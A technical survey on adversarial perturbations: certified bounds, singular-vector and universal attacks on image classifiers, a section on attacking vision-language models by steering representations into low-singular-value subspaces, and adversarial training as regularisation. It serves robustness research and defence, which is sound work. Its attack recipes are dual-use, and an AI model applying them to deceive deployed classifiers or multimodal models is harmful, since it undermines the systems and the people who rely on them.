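# Semidefinite and spectral relaxations of worst-case adversarial perturbation problems

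## What is a worst-case perturbation problem, and what mathematics does it need?

A worst-case perturbation problem is the optimisation problem of finding the most damaging change an attacker can make to an input when the size of the change is limited. The input is usually something for a trained classifier to label, such as an image, and the damage is a wrong label. Interest in these problems grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that a person may not notice but that change a neural network's output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2014. A series of proposed defences then failed against stronger attacks, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried to end this "arms race" with proofs in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*.

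Write $x$ for the input, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\mathcal{D}$ for the perturbation set, the set of changes the attacker may make. The problem is then

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{D}} \; L(x+\delta),$$

where $L$ measures damage. Nearly always $\mathcal{D}$ contains every $\delta$ whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the budget. With the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ the set is a ball. With the norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest absolute entry of $\delta$, it is a box, and each coordinate has its own limit: every pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the other pixels do. The same $\varepsilon$ means very different things in the two cases. A corner of the box lies at Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from $x$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, so for an image of 28 by 28 pixels the corners are 28 times as far away as the surface of the ball.

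$L$ can be chosen in several ways. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) uses the training loss, so the worst perturbation also produces the hardest training example. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) studies the output displacement $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$, which measures how far the vector of class scores moves. The margin is the natural choice for proofs about classification. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, and the margin of a wrong class is its score minus the score of the correct class. An attack succeeds when it makes the margin of some wrong class positive, so with ten classes the attacker has nine margins to try.

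### Attacks and certificates

For a neural network this maximisation is non-convex, and Raghunathan and colleagues describe the exact optimum over a box as computationally intractable. What one can do is trap it between two numbers. Let $\delta_A$ be whatever perturbation some attack returns, and let $R$ be the optimum of a relaxation, an easier problem over a larger set. Then

$$L(x+\delta_A) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{D}} L(x+\delta) \;\le\; R.$$

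The left inequality holds because $\delta_A$ is one of the candidates, the right one because adding candidates cannot lower a maximum.

Suppose $L$ is the margin. An attack that pushes $L$ above zero has found a perturbation that fools the classifier, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed a better $\delta$. If the relaxation's upper bound $R$ is negative, no perturbation in the set can fool the classifier, whereas $R>0$ may only mean that the relaxation is loose. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the classification, therefore has to come from an upper bound.

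The gap between the error an attack finds and the bound a relaxation proves can be wide. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps uphill on the loss and then returns to the perturbation set, produced errors on about 15% of the test images. Their relaxation proved that no attack within this limit could produce errors on more than 35%. The true worst-case error lies between these figures, and for roughly one image in five, PGD finds no error but the relaxation can't rule one out. Exact search would close the gap, but in 2018 it could take hours for a single image, even on a network with a few hundred hidden units.

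Whether one bounds the optimum from below or above also matters for training. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, so a training procedure that minimises the damage found by an attack can drift towards networks on which that particular attack happens to be weak. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that minimising an upper bound has the opposite, safer bias, because the bound is too high for networks on which it is loose, and the optimiser tends to avoid them.

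### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the two bounds are equal. Let $w$ be the weight vector of the wrong class minus that of the correct class, and $f(x)=w^\top x$ the margin. Then $f(x+\delta)=f(x)+w^\top\delta$, so the attacker only has to maximise $w^\top\delta$.

Over the box, we can maximize over each coordinate separately. The term $w_i\delta_i$ is at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, attained at $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Summing over the coordinates gives a maximum total damage of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Over the ball, the norm constraint couples the coordinates, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w^\top\delta\le\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Equality requires $\delta$ to point in the direction of $w$ and have norm $\varepsilon$, so the maximizer is $\delta=\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$.

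Both answers are instances of one formula. The dual norm of a norm $\|\cdot\|$ is

$$\|w\|_* = \max\{\,w^\top v : \|v\|\le 1\,\},$$

the most that a linear function with weights $w$ can gain from a step of size one. By scaling, a budget of $\varepsilon$ buys exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. For the norms $\|\cdot\|_p$ with $1<p<\infty$ Hölder's inequality identifies the dual as $\|\cdot\|_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$, and Roth and colleagues write out the perturbation that attains it:

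$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\frac{|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}}.$$

Setting $q=2$ recovers the ball case, and $q=1$ recovers the box case. When the budget instead limits the sum of absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and an optimal attack uses the whole budget on the coordinate with that weight.

If $w=(3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the box attacker moves each coordinate by the full $0.1$, choosing $\delta=(0.1,-0.1)$, and gains $0.1\times 7=0.7$. The ball attacker chooses $\delta=(0.06,-0.08)$ and gains $0.1\times 5=0.5$. If the margin of the wrong class starts at $-0.6$, the first attack succeeds, and the second calculation certifies that no attack in the ball can. The difference is modest in two dimensions, but with $d$ weights of equal size, $\|w\|_1$ is $\sqrt d$ times $\|w\|_2$, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large one.

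Solving the formula for the budget gives the smallest budget that reaches the decision boundary. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) derives it as the change in margin needed to reach the boundary, divided by the dual norm of the weights. In the example, this is $0.6/7\approx0.086$ for the box and $0.6/5=0.12$ for the ball.

The same perturbation also solves nonlinear problems, as long as $\delta$ enters only through $w^\top\delta$. The logistic and hinge losses, two common training losses for classifiers, never decrease when the margin of the wrong class increases, so the perturbation that maximises the margin also maximises these losses. For squared error in linear regression, the attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error, or in either direction if the error is zero. Maurya and colleagues give these solutions for an arbitrary norm.

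A neural network is not linear, but an attacker can approximate it as linear by using the gradient at $x$ in place of $w$. For the box, this gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a well-known one-step attack. Its output is an allowed perturbation, so the damage it causes is still a lower bound on the worst-case damage. But $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$ is no longer an upper bound, because the function may curve upwards away from $x$.

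### Why a convex quadratic is harder

Some quadratic problems remain easy for the same reason. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) considers the squared error of reconstructing an input from a single number $\beta^\top x$. The perturbation $\delta$ again affects the error only through one number, $r=\beta^\top\delta$, which ranges from $-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ to $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. A convex quadratic in one variable reaches its maximum at an endpoint of its interval, so comparing the error at the two endpoints gives the worst case.

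With several outputs there is no such single number. If a matrix $A$ maps inputs to outputs, the squared displacement is

$$\|A\delta\|_2^2=\delta^\top A^\top A\,\delta,$$

a convex quadratic in all coordinates of $\delta$ at once. Convexity is a blessing when one minimises, since any local minimum is then a global one. For maximisation it mainly says where to look: along any line segment a convex function is largest at one of the ends, so over a box the maximum sits at a corner. A box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, which for 784 pixels is about $10^{236}$.

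The problem is hard because of the products $\delta_i\delta_j$, which make the best sign for one coordinate depend on the signs of all the others. The number of corners alone does not make it hard, since a linear function also peaks at a corner and the sign rule finds it at once. The products can encode maximum cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If each node $i$ has a value $s_i=\pm1$ according to its group, then $\tfrac14(s_i-s_j)^2$ is 1 for a link that crosses between groups and 0 for one that does not, and the sum over all links is a convex quadratic on the box $[-1,1]^n$. Maximum cut is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The quadratic problem is therefore NP-hard too, as Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Look Inside the Black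 Box*, their survey of the work of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov.

*On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) notes that minimising a convex quadratic over a box takes polynomial time, whereas minimising a concave one, which is the attacker's problem with the sign flipped, is NP-hard. For box-constrained quadratic programs in general, it is NP-hard even to approximate a local minimiser. Individual instances can still be easy, and the difficulty depends heavily on the shape of the perturbation set. Over a ball, maximising $\|A\delta\|_2$ only requires finding one singular vector.

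### Singular values and three matrix norms

A matrix $A$ maps the unit circle to an ellipse (in higher dimensions, a sphere to an ellipsoid). The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of $A$. The right singular vectors $v_i$ are the input directions that $A$ maps onto those axes, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are the directions of the axes, so $Av_i=\sigma_iu_i$. The $v_i$ can be computed as the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, and the $\sigma_i$ as the square roots of its eigenvalues.

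The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works this out for

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $A^\top A$ by $(1,1)$ gives $45\,(1,1)$, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $5\,(1,-1)$. The singular values are therefore $\sigma_1=\sqrt{45}\approx6.71$ and $\sigma_2=\sqrt5\approx2.24$, with right singular vectors $v_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Applying $A$ to them and rescaling to length one yields the left singular vectors $u_1=(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $u_2=(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. (One may flip the sign of any $v_i$ together with its $u_i$.)

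The eigenvalues of $A$ itself are 3 and 5, which understate how far an attacker can move the output with a unit step. A unit step along either coordinate axis moves the output by 5, but one along the diagonal moves it by 6.71, because the two inputs' effects on the second output add up.

Three norms summarise the singular values of a matrix.

| Norm | Definition | Intuition | Value for $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
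| Spectral | largest singular value | the most the matrix can stretch a unit vector | $\sqrt{45}\approx6.71$ |
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of squared entries | the length of the matrix, read as one long vector | $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ |
| Nuclear | sum of the singular values | the total stretch over all axes | $4\sqrt5\approx8.94$ |

Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, point out that the spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms of a matrix are the norms $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, $\|\cdot\|_2$ and $\|\cdot\|_1$ of its list of singular values. Under the inner product $\langle X,Y\rangle=\sum_{ij}X_{ij}Y_{ij}$, the nuclear norm is dual to the spectral norm, just as $\|\cdot\|_1$ is dual to $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, and the Frobenius norm is its own dual.

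### Positive semidefinite matrices and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M\succeq0$, if $z^\top Mz\ge0$ for every vector $z$, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. Positive semidefinite matrices are the matrix counterpart of non-negative numbers. Every matrix of the form $A^\top A$ is positive semidefinite, since $z^\top A^\top Az=\|Az\|_2^2\ge0$. A symmetric matrix with positive entries may not be. For example, if $M$ has rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, then $z^\top Mz=-2$ at $z=(1,-1)$.

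A semidefinite program (SDP) optimises a linear function of a matrix under linear constraints and the condition that the matrix be positive semidefinite:

$$\max_X\;\langle C,X\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle B_k,X\rangle=b_k\ \text{for each }k,\qquad X\succeq0.$$

A semidefinite program is like a linear program with a positive semidefinite matrix in place of a list of non-negative numbers. An average of two positive semidefinite matrices is again positive semidefinite, so the problem is convex and every local optimum is global. Standard solvers can handle it but become slow on large instances. Semidefinite programs are useful for hard quadratic problems because $\delta^\top Q\delta$ is linear in the entries of the matrix $\delta\delta^\top$. *Tight semidefinite programming relaxations for sparse box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) describes the relaxations built on this as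 the most popular convex ones for quadratics over a box.

Recht and colleagues express the spectral norm itself as a small SDP, in minimisation form:

$$\|A\|=\min_t\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}tI&A\\A^\top&tI\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

For the matrix $A$ above, the block matrix has eigenvalues $t\pm6.71$ and $t\pm2.24$, so the constraint holds exactly when $t\ge\sqrt{45}$. Any feasible $t$ is a certificate that no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can move the output by more than $t\varepsilon$, and the smallest feasible $t$ makes this bound exact. At $t=7$, for example, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.29, so the output can move by at most $7\varepsilon$.

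## When is the top singular vector the best attack?

The top right singular vector is the best attack when the map from input to output is linear, the budget is Euclidean, and the damage is the distance the output moves. Let $J$ be the matrix of the map. For a neural network $f$, $J$ is the Jacobian at the input $x$, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate, so that $f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J\delta$ for small $\delta$. The attacker's problem is

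$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_2 .$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length one, so any perturbation has the form $\delta=\sum_i c_iv_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2\le\varepsilon^2$. Since $Jv_i=\sigma_iu_i$ and the $u_i$ are perpendicular too,

$$\|J\delta\|_2^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2c_i^2\;\le\;\sigma_1^2\sum_ic_i^2\;\le\;\sigma_1^2\varepsilon^2 .$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $\delta=\pm\varepsilon v_1$, so the largest displacement is $\varepsilon\sigma_1$. If $\sigma_1>\sigma_2$, no other perturbation achieves it.

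For the matrix $A$ of the previous section and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best perturbation is $0.1\,(1,1)/\sqrt2\approx(0.071,0.071)$. It moves the output by $(0.21,0.64)$, a distance of $0.1\sqrt{45}\approx0.67$.

The same expansion helps explain why random noise changes the outputs so little. In a random direction each $c_i^2$ averages $\varepsilon^2/d$, so the root-mean-square displacement is $\varepsilon\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$, where $\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. If a network has 3,072 inputs (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) and ten outputs, its Jacobian has at most ten non-zero singular values, so $\|J\|_F\le\sqrt{10}\,\sigma_1$. To first order, the top singular vector moves the outputs of this network at least $\sqrt{3072/10}\approx17.5$ times as far as typical noise of the same length.

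With only one output, such as the loss or a single margin, $J$ is the row vector $g^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient. Its only non-zero singular value is $\|g\|_2$, and $v_1=g/\|g\|_2$ is the normalised gradient, which is the ball attack on a linear classifier from the previous section.

### What changes when a condition fails

The proof has four conditions, and dropping any one of them can make some other direction better.

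| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Euclidean budget | A single coordinate or a corner of the box can beat $v_1$, and finding the best perturbation can become NP-hard |
| Euclidean damage | A shorter displacement can do more harm if it points in a worse direction |
| Linear map | $J$ varies from point to point, so the best direction depends on $\varepsilon$ |
| No offset | If the damage is $\lVert b+J\delta\rVert_2$ with $b\ne0$, the two signs of $v_1$ may differ in value, and for small budgets $J^\top b$ is the better direction (when it isn't zero); the next section treats this case |

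The condition on the damage is easy to overlook, but it matters for a classifier, which changes its answer when a margin changes sign, however far the scores have moved. Suppose the two outputs of $A$ are the scores of a wrong class and of the correct class, in that order. The perturbation changes the margin, the wrong score minus the correct one, by $-\delta_1-5\delta_2$. The best attack on the margin is $\delta=-\varepsilon(1,5)/\sqrt{26}$, which increases it by $\sqrt{26}\,\varepsilon\approx5.10\varepsilon$. The top singular vector increases it by $4.24\varepsilon$ with the right sign and decreases it by the same amount with the wrong sign. It moves the scores further than the best attack does ($6.71\varepsilon$ against $5.72\varepsilon$), but part of that movement shifts both scores equally, which doesn't change the margin.

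A step along the top singular vector can leave the margin unchanged. Let $J$ have rows $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. Its right singular vectors are the coordinate axes, with singular values of about 14.1 and 1.41. A step along the top one adds the same amount to both scores, so the margin does not change. A step of length $\varepsilon$ along the bottom one changes the margin by $2\varepsilon$, the largest change possible in the ball. An attacker who wants to change the label should therefore use the derivatives of the margins instead of those of the scores.

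An attacker who wants particular scores needs several singular vectors at once. If the goal is an output change $t$ that the linear map can produce, the shortest perturbation that produces it is

$$\delta=\sum_{i:\,\sigma_i>0}\frac{u_i^\top t}{\sigma_i}\,v_i .$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts more weight on weak directions, since the attacker has to push harder along them. To raise only the first output of $A$, for example, the attacker needs nine times as much of $v_2$ as of $v_1$.

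In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right Singular Vectors*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) introduce RisingAttacK, which tries to make a network give its $K$ highest scores to $K$ chosen classes in a chosen order. The method repeatedly optimises a linear combination of the right singular vectors of the Jacobian from image to scores, restricted by the target ranking. They tested it on two convolutional networks and two transformers, with $K$ from 1 to 30, using ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report that it consistently beat QuadAttacK, the previous best method, on a measure that combines success rate with perturbation size.

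### One perturbation for many inputs

Suppose the attacker must choose one $\delta$ in advance and add it to many inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with Jacobians $J_1,\dots,J_n$. The total squared displacement is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|J_i\delta\|_2^2=\delta^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^nJ_i^\top J_i\Big)\delta .$$

The best direction is now the top eigenvector of $\sum_iJ_i^\top J_i$. This is also the top right singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking the $J_i$ vertically, so the proof above applies unchanged.

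How much the attacker loses by using a single perturbation depends on how much the inputs share their sensitive directions. If all the $J_i$ have the same top right singular vector, the loss is zero. If each input has a single output and the $n$ gradients are perpendicular and equally long, every direction in their span gives the same total, which is $1/n$ of the total from separate perturbations. So if a single perturbation works on most images, the network must have similar weaknesses at many inputs.

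### Other norms

The $p\to q$ operator norm generalises the spectral norm to other budgets and other measures of damage:

$$\|J\|_{p\to q}=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le1}\|J\delta\|_q .$$

Roth and colleagues list the nine combinations of the norms 1, 2 and ∞. The table below adds the value of each combination for the matrix $A$, which is small enough that we can compute the values by hand, even for combinations where the general problem is hard.

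| Budget | Damage: sum of absolute output changes | Damage: Euclidean displacement | Damage: largest output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute input changes ($p=1$) | largest absolute column sum: 7 | longest column: 5 | largest absolute entry: 5 |
| Ball ($p=2$) | NP-hard: 8.60 | spectral norm: 6.71 | longest row: 6.40 |
| Box ($p=\infty$) | NP-hard: 12 | NP-hard: 9.49 | largest absolute row sum: 9 |

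The problem in the first row is easy to solve because the set $\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon$ has only $2d$ corners, each of which puts the whole budget on one coordinate. The damage is convex, so it is largest at a corner, and changing coordinate $j$ alone changes the output by $\varepsilon$ times column $j$. The top singular vector need not be the best attack here. Scaled to fit the budget, $v_1$ becomes $\varepsilon(0.5,0.5)$ and moves the output of $A$ by $4.74\varepsilon$, while changing either coordinate alone moves it by $5\varepsilon$.

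The last column is easy because the attacker can treat each output as a separate linear function, maximize it using the dual norm, and keep the best result.

The three remaining cases lack such a shortcut. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, write the operator norm as a maximum over two vectors,

$$\|J\|_{p\to q}=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le1}\;\max_{\|y\|_{q^*}\le1}\;y^\top J\delta ,\qquad \frac1q+\frac1{q^*}=1 .$$

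With either vector fixed, the problem in the other is linear and has an explicit solution, but optimizing both together is hard. NP-hardness concerns problems of growing size, however, so exact search can still be possible for a classifier with few classes. For $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, the best $y$ has entries $\pm1$. With ten outputs there are 512 such vectors up to an overall sign, and the sign rule gives the best $\delta$ for each. This search is infeasible for hidden layers with hundreds of thousands of outputs. A later section covers relaxations that bound the box problem from above.

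### The generalised power method

The two-vector form suggests an algorithm that solves for $y$ and $\delta$ in turn. David Boyd published it in 1974. Here $\psi_r(z)$ denotes the vector with entries $\mathrm{sign}(z_i)|z_i|^{r-1}$, and $p^*$ is the number with $1/p+1/p^*=1$.

1. Start from a random $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p=1$.
2. Compute the output change $b=J\delta$.
3. Weight the outputs by $y=\psi_q(b)$.
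4. Carry the weights back to the input: $d=J^\top y$.
5. Replace $\delta$ by $\psi_{p^*}(d)$, rescaled so that $\|\delta\|_p=1$.
6. Repeat from step 2 until $\|J\delta\|_q$ stops growing, then multiply $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$.

For the box, step 5 takes the sign of every entry of $d$. For $p=q=2$, one round multiplies $\delta$ by $J^\top J$ and normalises, which is the power method for a top eigenvector. On $A$, starting from $(1,0)$, two rounds increase the displacement from 5 to 6.672 and then to 6.708. Each round multiplies the ratio of $\delta$'s $v_2$ component to its $v_1$ component by $\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2=1/9$.

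The algorithm never has to form $J$ itself, because steps 2 and 4 use only products with $J$ and $J^\top$, which deep-learning software computes with passes through the network. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) estimates that storing the full matrix for one layer of the image classifier VGG-19 and 64 images would take about 30 terabytes.

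The displacement cannot fall from one round to the next, because each half-step maximises $y^\top J\delta$ over one of the two vectors. With Euclidean norms on both sides this is enough to reach the global maximum from almost every starting point, provided $\sigma_1>\sigma_2$. Other norms give no such assurance. Take any $J$ with

$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}10&1&1\\1&4&-3\\1&-3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and let the budget be the box. All entries of the top singular vector have the same sign, so an attacker who starts there moves to the corner $(1,1,1)$, where the displacement is $\sqrt{16}=4$. Multiplying the corner by $J^\top J$ gives $(12,2,2)$, whose signs are again $(1,1,1)$, and the algorithm stops. The corner $(1,1,-1)$ gives $\sqrt{24}\approx4.90$. A new random start may find it, but nothing in the output tells the attacker that a better corner exists. The result is therefore only a lower bound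 on the operator norm.

### Universal attacks on image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already shown that a single perturbation can make a network misclassify most images. Their method went through a dataset one image at a time, computing a step towards the decision boundary for each. Khrulkov and Oseledets replaced this with one singular-vector problem. They stacked the Jacobians of a hidden layer for 64 images and ran the generalised power method with a box budget ($p=\infty$) and $q=10$. A large $q$ gives more weight to large changes in a few hidden units. They scaled the resulting perturbation so that no pixel value changed by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, added it to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changed.

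The best layer gave fooling rates of 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. It was the second pooling layer in the two VGG networks and the first convolution in ResNet50, all near the input. The attack needed few images. With 16 images instead of 64, the rate for VGG-19 was still 56%. With $q=5$, that rate levelled off at about 63%. By the paper's estimate, 30 rounds with 32 images take about a minute on one graphics card. On the same hardware, the older method took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%. According to its original paper, it needs around 3,000 images to reach 60%.

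Khrulkov and Oseledets reason that a large change in a hidden layer will probably cause a large change in the final scores. This is a heuristic, because later layers may shrink the change or turn it into a direction that doesn't affect the label. In their experiments, the perturbation with the largest linearised effect on a given layer is evidently not always the one that changes the most labels. In VGG-16, the singular value was 1,166 for the second pooling layer and 6,283 for a later layer, yet the fooling rates were 52% and 50%. Singular values are hard to compare across layers, however, because each layer has its own scale. VGG-16 was also more vulnerable to the perturbation computed for VGG-19, which had a fooling rate of 60%, than to its own.

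Kuvshinova and colleagues added a limit on how many pixels may change. After the backward step, their algorithm keeps the largest entries of $d$ and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number of entries it keeps so that the search doesn't settle too early. They computed each perturbation from 256 images, let it alter 5% of the pixels, and compared it with the dense singular-vector attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets. The fooling rates for seven of their nine ImageNet models show the range.

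| Model | Sparse attack | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT base (transformer) | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT base (transformer) | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The two columns use different perturbation budgets. The sparse attack could change a pixel value by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the dense attack by at most 10/255. In a 224 by 224 image, 5% of the pixels is about 2,509. At full strength, changing just one colour channel in each of them gives a perturbation of Euclidean length about 50, compared with about 15 for the dense attack. So the comparison supports the claim that a few strong changes can do great damage, but it doesn't show that sparse singular vectors are the better attack at equal budget. Still, on ResNet152, the sparse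 attack matched the dense attack's fooling rate by altering only 0.27% of the pixels.

The best $q$ also changed. The strongest sparse attack on all nine models used $q=1$, which favors small changes spread over many hidden units, and larger values also weakened the dense attack on most models. Since $q$ is chosen by searching over results, not derived from theory, these attacks are perhaps best described as good heuristics that use singular vectors.

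### Bottom singular vectors in vision-language models

Kuvshinova and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tsymboi and colleagues that extends the layerwise attack to language models. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models through the Lens of Intermediate Spectral Subspaces* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, that at first seems to be the opposite of the results above. The attack changes the image so that the vectors entering a weight matrix $W$ inside the model lie mostly along the bottom right singular vectors of $W$, the directions that $W$ shrinks most.

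The experiments used Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 with 100 ImageNet images, a box budget between 0.002 and 0.005, and the question "What is shown in the image?". Each attack was scored by how closely the model's answer still resembled its answer for the clean image. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack lowered resemblance, as measured by overlapping word sequences, by a further 31% to 98% relative to the strongest rival attack. The largest further reduction was 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3% on Gemma 3. In a direct comparison on Qwen2.5-VL, steering towards the top singular vectors did only minor damage.

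This does not contradict the theorem, because the bottom singular vectors describe where the whole representation ends up, while the theorem is about the change. If the clean vector entering $W$ is $v_1$ and the attacked one is $v_2$, the output changes by $\sigma_2u_2-\sigma_1u_1$, which has length $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$. When $\sigma_2$ is small, nearly all of that length comes from the loss of $v_1$. An attacker who pushes a representation into the bottom subspace removes the components that $W$ would have amplified. The singular vectors here are also those of single weight matrices, not of the Jacobian from image to output.

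The proposed explanation for the differences between models is less well supported than the attack results. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say the attack strongly affects Qwen2.5-VL because its weight matrices nearly erase more directions than those of the other models. But by their own count, the smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 25% of the matrices they examined in Qwen2.5-VL, 28% in LLaVA-1.5 and 12% in Gemma 3. They also chose which layers to attack by how well the attack worked on a small validation set.

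### Adversarial training as operator-norm regularisation

If the top singular vector is the best attack on a linear map, then training against attacks should reduce the top singular value. Roth and colleagues make this precise for adversarial training, which adds a penalty for the damage an attack does to each training example. Their networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU cell is a region of inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive units. Within a cell, the network is exactly linear up to a constant, so its Jacobian does not change.

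The theorem has three conditions:

- the whole perturbation set around $x$ lies inside the ReLU cell of $x$;
- the attack is projected gradient ascent on the displacement $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q$ under a $p$-norm budget, with $p$ and $q$ each equal to 1, 2 or ∞;
- the step size tends to infinity.

Under these conditions the attack performs exactly the updates of the generalised power method on $J$. The proof follows one round. An enormous step followed by projection discards the old position, so the new perturbation is $\varepsilon$ times the latest direction $v$. Inside the cell the displacement is then exactly $\varepsilon Jv$. Differentiating its $q$-norm produces the weights of step 3, and the backward pass through the network multiplies them by $J^\top$. The training objective becomes

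$$\text{ordinary loss}+\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p\to q},$$

averaged over the training examples, with $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Because $J(x)$ belongs to the individual example, the penalty is data-dependent.

In the NP-hard cases the updates still agree, but both procedures may stop at the same suboptimal corner. The equivalence is then between two heuristics, neither of which necessarily minimises the true operator norm.

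To test the link, Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 1.75, a direct penalty on the top singular value of $J(x)$, and an older penalty on the spectral norm of each weight matrix. They set the penalties so that the last three methods had roughly the same accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training reached 83.6%, the Jacobian penalty 84.6% and the weight penalty 81.5%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary training.

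Roth and colleagues measured the singular values and vectors of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both made the singular values much smaller, and the two networks were about equally robust to the attack at every budget tested. The weight penalty left the singular values almost unchanged and added little robustness, although it reduced clean accuracy more. The attacks aligned most closely with the top singular vectors and less with each lower one.

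The experiments go beyond what the theorem covers, because the attacks maximised cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and took ten steps of finite size. With cross-entropy, the output weights in each round are the predicted class probabilities minus the true label, which may not align with the top left singular vector. The finite steps seem to matter less, since robustness rose with the training step size and then levelled off, even at very large values. Similar robustness curves are what we would expect if the equivalence held approximately, though they don't prove that the two training methods are the same.

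*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives some independent support. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at perturbed inputs, although it contains no explicit penalty on the Jacobian. Penalising the Frobenius norm directly lowered it much further, to 0.055 against 0.143. Roth and colleagues expect such a penalty to protect less well than one on the spectral norm, because it reflects the top singular value only indirectly. (They describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, which is the nuclear norm, but the argument needs only that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm.)

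### When the budget outgrows the linear approximation

If the Jacobian $J(x+\delta)$ differs from $J(x)$ by at most $M\|\delta\|_2$ in spectral norm, the linear approximation of the output has error at most $M\varepsilon^2/2$. Dividing by the linear estimate $\varepsilon\sigma_1$ bounds the relative error by $M\varepsilon/(2\sigma_1)$, which doubles when the budget $\varepsilon$ doubles.

A ReLU network behaves differently: the error is zero inside the cell and can grow quickly outside it. Consider

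$$f(\delta)=\delta_1+10\max(0,\,\delta_2-0.1).$$

At $\delta=0$ the second term is inactive and the gradient is $(1,0)$. The attack $(\varepsilon,0)$ is exactly optimal for budgets up to 0.1. At a budget of 0.2 it gains 0.2, but the best perturbation, which points almost entirely along the second coordinate, gains about 1.01. This direction can't be found from the Jacobian at zero, because the second term doesn't contribute to it.

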